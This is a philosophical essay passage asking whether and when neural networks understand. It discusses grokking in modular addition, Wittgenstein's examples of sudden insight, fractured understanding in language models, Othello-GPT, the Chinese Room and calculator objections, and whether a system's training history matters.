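People often seem to understand something in a single moment. In Wittgenstein's example, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, who has been looking for the rule, exclaims "Now I can go on!" The second person may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or continued the series without thinking of anything in particular. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding. The formula, for example, could occur to someone who did not understand it. Thinking of the formula justifies the exclamation only in certain circumstances, which presumably include the person's training in algebra.

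Even in people, therefore, a sudden experience of insight is not proof of understanding. The textbook's phrase "aha moment" also implies that the network experienced something, and a jump in accuracy is not evidence of that.

Wittgenstein also discusses a pupil who is learning to read aloud. At first the pupil gets words right by accident, but after a while the teacher says that the pupil can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first unless we define it, for example as the first of 50 words in a row that the pupil reads correctly. But for a machine that works like a player piano, the answer is the first word it read after someone connected certain parts with wires. Wittgenstein then considers the objection that we could find such a moment in the pupil too if we knew enough about the brain.

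Researchers can test this idea in neural networks because they can inspect every weight at any point in training. In modular addition, they found that the circuit strengthened over thousands of epochs, with no moment at which a missing part was connected. Knowing the mechanism lets us measure how far the change has gone, but not decide how much of the circuit is enough for understanding. In this respect, the network is more like the pupil than the player piano, and anyone who wants an exact starting point for understanding has to choose a cut-off.

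### From one rule to a subject

Modular addition is a single operation, but understanding a subject involves many rules and the connections between them. Freeborn uses the example of planetary orbits. Kepler could derive the positions of planets from ellipses but could not explain why orbits are elliptical. Newton showed that the ellipses follow from an inverse-square law of gravity, and Gauss's work suggested why a force that spreads out evenly in three dimensions might obey such a law. Even if each insight came suddenly, understanding of orbits deepened over about two centuries.

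Sudden steps can therefore add up to gradual progress, as they do in the quantization model of scaling laws. But if understanding depends on connections between rules, it will accelerate even when a learner acquires the rules at a constant rate. Twenty rules form 190 possible pairs. A learner who knows ten rules has half of them but can connect only 45 pairs, or 24 per cent. This assumes that a learner can combine any two rules as soon as it has learned both, which language models often fail to do.

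The rules may also never form a unified whole. Freeborn suggests that deep learning systems usually have "fractured" understanding, made up of pieces that work well locally but share few general principles. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar mixture in language models. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at about 92 while others worked out its final digits, and together they gave 95. Each mechanism is more general than a memorized sum, but none does addition by itself.

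### Could a network have the rule and still not understand?

Some sceptics think that neither accuracy nor circuits can show understanding. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages well by following a book of instructions, but Searle says that the person does not understand the messages. The same person could carry out the network's trigonometric method with pencil and paper without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers, so on this view the method's compactness does not show understanding.

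Beckmann and Queloz discuss another objection, that researchers may find structure in a network that the network does not represent. A climate model can produce jet streams, and a suitable program could detect them, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

In reply, the two philosophers cite Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with linear tests. When they altered this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which suggests that it was using the representation. Krakauer and colleagues consider this causal evidence weak and cite a study that describes the internal board as a large "bag of heuristics". Their objection is weaker for modular addition, where the network clearly relies on the key frequencies.

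Calculators are a more difficult case for Beckmann and Queloz. A calculator also uses one method for all sums and gets new ones right, but few people would say it understands addition. They could reply that the network found its method during training that favoured simple solutions, which is one of the features they count in its favour. But if someone typed the finished network's weights into another computer, the copy would work in exactly the same way without having been trained. Either the copy understands modular addition, in which case it is hard to see why a calculator doesn't understand addition, or understanding depends on a system's history as well as on how it works.

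Some philosophers accept that a system's training history matters to what its outputs are about. According to Chen, Grimm and colleagues, an image classifier's "class 949" may be about strawberries because people trained the system on photographs of strawberries. The modular addition network received arbitrary symbols with no link to counting or clocks. The missing link is arguably less of a problem here than it would be for strawberries, because modular addition consists entirely of relations between its elements, and the network learned those relations.

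Others hold that understanding requires conscious experience. There is no accepted way to measure experience, so on this view we could not tell from an accuracy curve or a circuit whether understanding began suddenly, gradually or at all. Freeborn responds with a limited notion of understanding that leaves experience out. Sceptics may not want to call this understanding, but experiments can still show when a network stopped depending on stored answers.
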